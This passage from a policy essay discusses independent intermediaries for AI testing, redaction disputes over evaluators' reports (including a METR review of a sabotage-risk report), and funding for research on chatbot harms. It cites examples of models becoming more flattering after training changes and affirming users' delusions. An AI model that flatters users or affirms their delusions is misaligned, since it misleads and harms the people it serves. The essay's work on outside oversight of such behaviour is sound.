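**An independent intermediary** could fill that gap by contract. Industry has created its own inspectors before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices. An intermediary for AI testing could keep a list of approved testers and employ someone, bound to secrecy, to compare the full report with the company's proposed cuts.

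Suppose an evaluator working inside the company that makes Lumen finds that rewarding longer conversations in training raised the share of flattering replies from 12% to 19%. The company wants to remove the whole passage. The intermediary might rule that publishing the exact weight of the reward would help a competitor, but that publishing its existence and effect would not. Readers would then learn what caused the flattery, but not the weight of the reward.

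METR has already done part of this job. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its public review covered the redactions (METR, 2026). But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a report from February, did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. METR could not overrule the company in either review.

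Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already allows a regulator to overrule a company. The FRONTIER Act would give American officials a weaker power to ask for a review of an excessive redaction.

Governments also have reasons for secrecy. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A regulator that could overrule a company's cuts to testers' reports would be more useful if it also had to publish its reasons.

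Only legislation, among these routes, can get a tester into a company that doesn't want one. Until it exists, the easiest improvement is a contract clause naming someone outside the company to settle disputes over cuts to the tester's report. A company that already lets evaluators see its secrets would give up little by showing the disputed passages to one more person under the same duty of confidentiality.

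### Researchers who study behavioural harm

None of METR's three projects was about flattery, delusion or emotional dependence. Transluce came closer to inside access when OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymised patterns from their users' chats, but its staff did not work in the companies' offices. Researchers who want to know why a chatbot harms people would need an agreement that covers that question.

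The dates an investigation covers would matter as much as the question it examines. Before OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update, it ran an A/B test and its expert testers expressed doubts. Investigators with records only from launch day onwards could have measured the flattery but would have missed the decision to release the update.

Cost would be another obstacle. OpenAI's researcher programme offers at most $1,000 in credits, and the investigators at OpenAI used about 400 times that amount. A study of flattery might need much less, but a university team could not provide eleven weeks of staff time unpaid, and taking a salary from the company would compromise its independence. A pooled fund would help these researchers more than it would help METR, if it paid for work on ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones.

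The company also has a weaker case for controlling publication here. A competitor with a subscription could measure how often the public app affirms a delusion, so publishing that count reveals no secrets. Training rewards and internal test results are more sensitive, but a report can usually describe their effect on users without giving the details a competitor would need.

Researchers outside the company can publish first, which gives them one advantage over those inside. If a university team showed that Lumen had become more flattering after an update, an evaluator could then go into the company to find out why. Even if the company cut the evaluator's explanation, the university team's finding would already be public.
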